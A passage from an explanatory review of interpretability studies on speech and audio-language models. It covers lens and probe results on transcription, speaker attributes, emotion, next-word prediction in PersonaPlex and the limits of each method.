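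Spelling could help show where a model uses context, though. "Night" and "knight" sound the same, so a model can write the "k" only by using the context. A lens over letters could find the layer at which the "k" first scores highly, which a lens over phones could not do. Some developers also apply the CTC loss to middle layers, which would give those layers trained readouts but also change what they learn, as SpidR's prediction heads do.

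### Language models with audio input

Most audio-language models convert an encoder's output into vectors that are placed in the text sequence, as vision-language models do with image patches. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) used the embedding lens to test which tokens these vectors resemble, after subtracting the average token input vector from both the audio vectors and the tokens' input vectors.

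They used 1,000 recordings in each of 12 languages and compared the closest tokens with the words spoken. A word counted as transcribed if one token matched it exactly. If not, they looked for its translation, then for a word with a similar meaning, and finally for tokens containing more than half of its sounds in order.

In SALMONN and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, over 90% of the closest tokens were English for every language. Qwen2-Audio also had many Chinese tokens. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the tokens often matched the meaning of the speech. In one French sentence, "mort" gave "died" and "mardi" ("Tuesday") gave "Sunday". In Phi-4, the tokens mostly matched the sound instead, so the French "mari" ("husband") gave "aris" and "ari".

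Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the encoders. The first two models use Whisper, which learned both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, while Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe. The three models differ in many other ways, but Shim and colleagues compared two similar recognisers, only one of which had learned to translate. That one was better at matching recordings with the same meaning in different languages, even when the sentences had no names or other words that sound alike.

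At most about half of the words were decipherable by any of the four criteria. The matching is also lenient, since a short word can share half its sounds with an unrelated token by chance. Models that use more vectors per word have more chances to match, and Qwen2-Audio produces a vector every 40 milliseconds, compared with every 340 milliseconds for SALMONN.

Linear probes can find words that a token readout misses. Sternberg and colleagues compared probes with the logit lens on 2,100 natural recordings, using models that take speech units as input. The spoken word was in the logit lens's top ten in 71.7% of cases for a model built from Llama, but in only 40.8% for one built from Qwen. Linear probes found the word in 89.4% and 88.0% of cases, respectively. The words are thus almost equally available to a probe in both models, but the Qwen model encodes them along directions that fit its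 output matrix less well. The probes were trained on five million labelled positions, so they may have done part of the recognition themselves.

### Emotion, gender and animal sounds

A language model's vocabulary also has words for things that a transcript omits. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to three audio-language models at the end of prompts such as "The speaker's gender is", using 500 recordings for each attribute. At each layer, they checked whether the correct label scored higher than the other labels. "Sad" had to outscore "happy", "angry", "fear" and "disgust", but not the rest of the vocabulary, so a layer could be counted as correct without "sad" being among its ten highest-scoring tokens.

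At the last layer, this measure is the model's accuracy:

| Attribute | Chance | DeSTA2 | Qwen-Audio | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 50% | 85.0% | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| Language spoken | 12.5% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 90.5% |
| Speaker's emotion | 20% | 33.5% | 43.2% | 64.4% |
| Animal making the sound | 11% | 18.7% | 68.2% | 88.8% |

Yang and colleagues report that the score rises with depth for questions the models get right. For questions they get wrong, it peaks in a middle layer and then falls. Part of this pattern follows from how they sorted the questions, because the score must end at 100% for correct answers and 0% for wrong ones. Only the height of the middle peak is therefore informative.

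They also found that models tend to be more accurate on attributes that become readable earlier. For DeSTA2, the correlation between accuracy and the average depth of the information was −0.75. For the two Qwen models, the correlation was significant only when the researchers left out gender. Easy attributes may be both quicker to identify and easier to answer questions about, so the correlation doesn't show that early recognition improves the answer.

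In a more useful experiment, Yang and colleagues prevented the last position ("is") from attending to the audio. Accuracy usually dropped substantially, even though earlier text positions could still attend to it. The models seem to retrieve the attribute from the audio only when they are about to name it, so a lens applied to the word "emotion" in the prompt may show little about the speaker's emotion.

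### Words the user hasn't said yet

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* examined what PersonaPlex predicts while it listens. PersonaPlex outputs text and audio at every step, but the text is mostly padding while the user talks. In the middle layers, the logit lens returned words the user was about to say. After the user said "explain their", it gave "own" and "pro", and the user's next word was "pros". After "pros and", it gave "con" and "cons".

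Any language model could easily make these predictions given the sentence so far. They show that PersonaPlex converts speech into something close enough to text for ordinary next-word prediction, even while its output is silence. The paper shows only a few such examples. Its measurements over 100 synthetic queries use the probability of the user's next audio code instead of the next word. In middle layers, this probability was high while the user spoke and fell quickly afterwards. When the user interrupted the model, it took about 0.6 seconds to recover.

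The delay hurt PersonaPlex's answers to questions whose first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?" It answered 49% correctly when it had been silent and 28% when the question interrupted it. The researchers then added the difference between its average listening and speaking states at layer 23 when the interruption began, which raised the score on interrupting questions to 45%. They had tuned the layer and strength on the same questions, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. This is causal evidence for a listening direction, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the direction for "cons".

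### What a transcript leaves out

Two people can say "I'm fine" in different voices and moods and get the same transcript, but the audio model's encoder keeps much of what distinguishes them. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on Whisper's encoder that identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25. Asking Qwen2-Audio directly for the speaker's gender gave 87.8% accuracy.

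Another probe separated clean from difficult recordings with 90.0% accuracy. The researchers treat this as detecting noise, but the labels come from LibriSpeech, which divides speakers by how hard they were to transcribe, so accents and voices may contribute too. A probe for four English accents reached 79.0% accuracy at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25, where chance is 25%. The paper also reports 97.0% at layer 22, which is hard to reconcile with the other two figures.

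Emotion is harder to recover. In *Behind the Scenes*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the states of frozen Whisper encoders to distinguish angry, happy, sad and neutral speech. On average it identified 43 to 64% of the examples of each emotion, depending on the encoder's size. Training small changes to the encoder's attention layers raised this to 67 to 77%, with the largest rise in whisper-large-v3, from 43% to 77%. Poor classifier results on the unmodified states therefore show only that emotion is hard to read from them, not that it is missing from the recording or that the encoder can't capture it.

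A transcript can also contain words when nobody spoke. Glazer and colleagues took recordings without speech, some from collections of music and sound effects, that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. A probe on the decoder's states distinguished them perfectly from real speech at layers 10 to 28. The speech and the other sounds came from different collections, which may have made the task easier, but the result suggests that such a probe could flag invented transcripts. To identify a melody or an instrument, a researcher would need further probes, or a model whose output includes words for them.

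### Transcription tokens or speech units

The two kinds of list have nearly opposite strengths on the first three of the four questions:

| Question | Transcription tokens | Speech units |
|---|---|---|
| Is the list built into the output? | Yes in a decoder, and at every frame with CTC; no in Whisper's encoder | Yes in HuBERT for hidden frames, and in spoken language models |
| Do the items mean something to people? | Yes, apart from fragments | Only after someone labels them |
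| Does the list cover what the model represents? | Words, but little about the voice or other sounds | Short stretches of sound, with some loss of tone |
| Does the model compute with these directions? | Unknown | Unknown |

Whisper's encoder may be worth describing with both units and transcripts. Units could describe its early layers, where the decoder returns nothing, and transcripts its last ones.

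On the fourth question, none of these lens studies tests whether swapping one word's direction for another's changes a later step. A researcher could adapt the spider and ant test to an audio-language model by playing a dog's bark, asking how many legs the animal has, and swapping the "dog" direction for "hen". If the answer changed from four to two, the model would be using a word direction to reason about a sound. The attention experiment by Yang and colleagues gives some reason to expect the swap to fail, because the question never prompts the model to name the animal.
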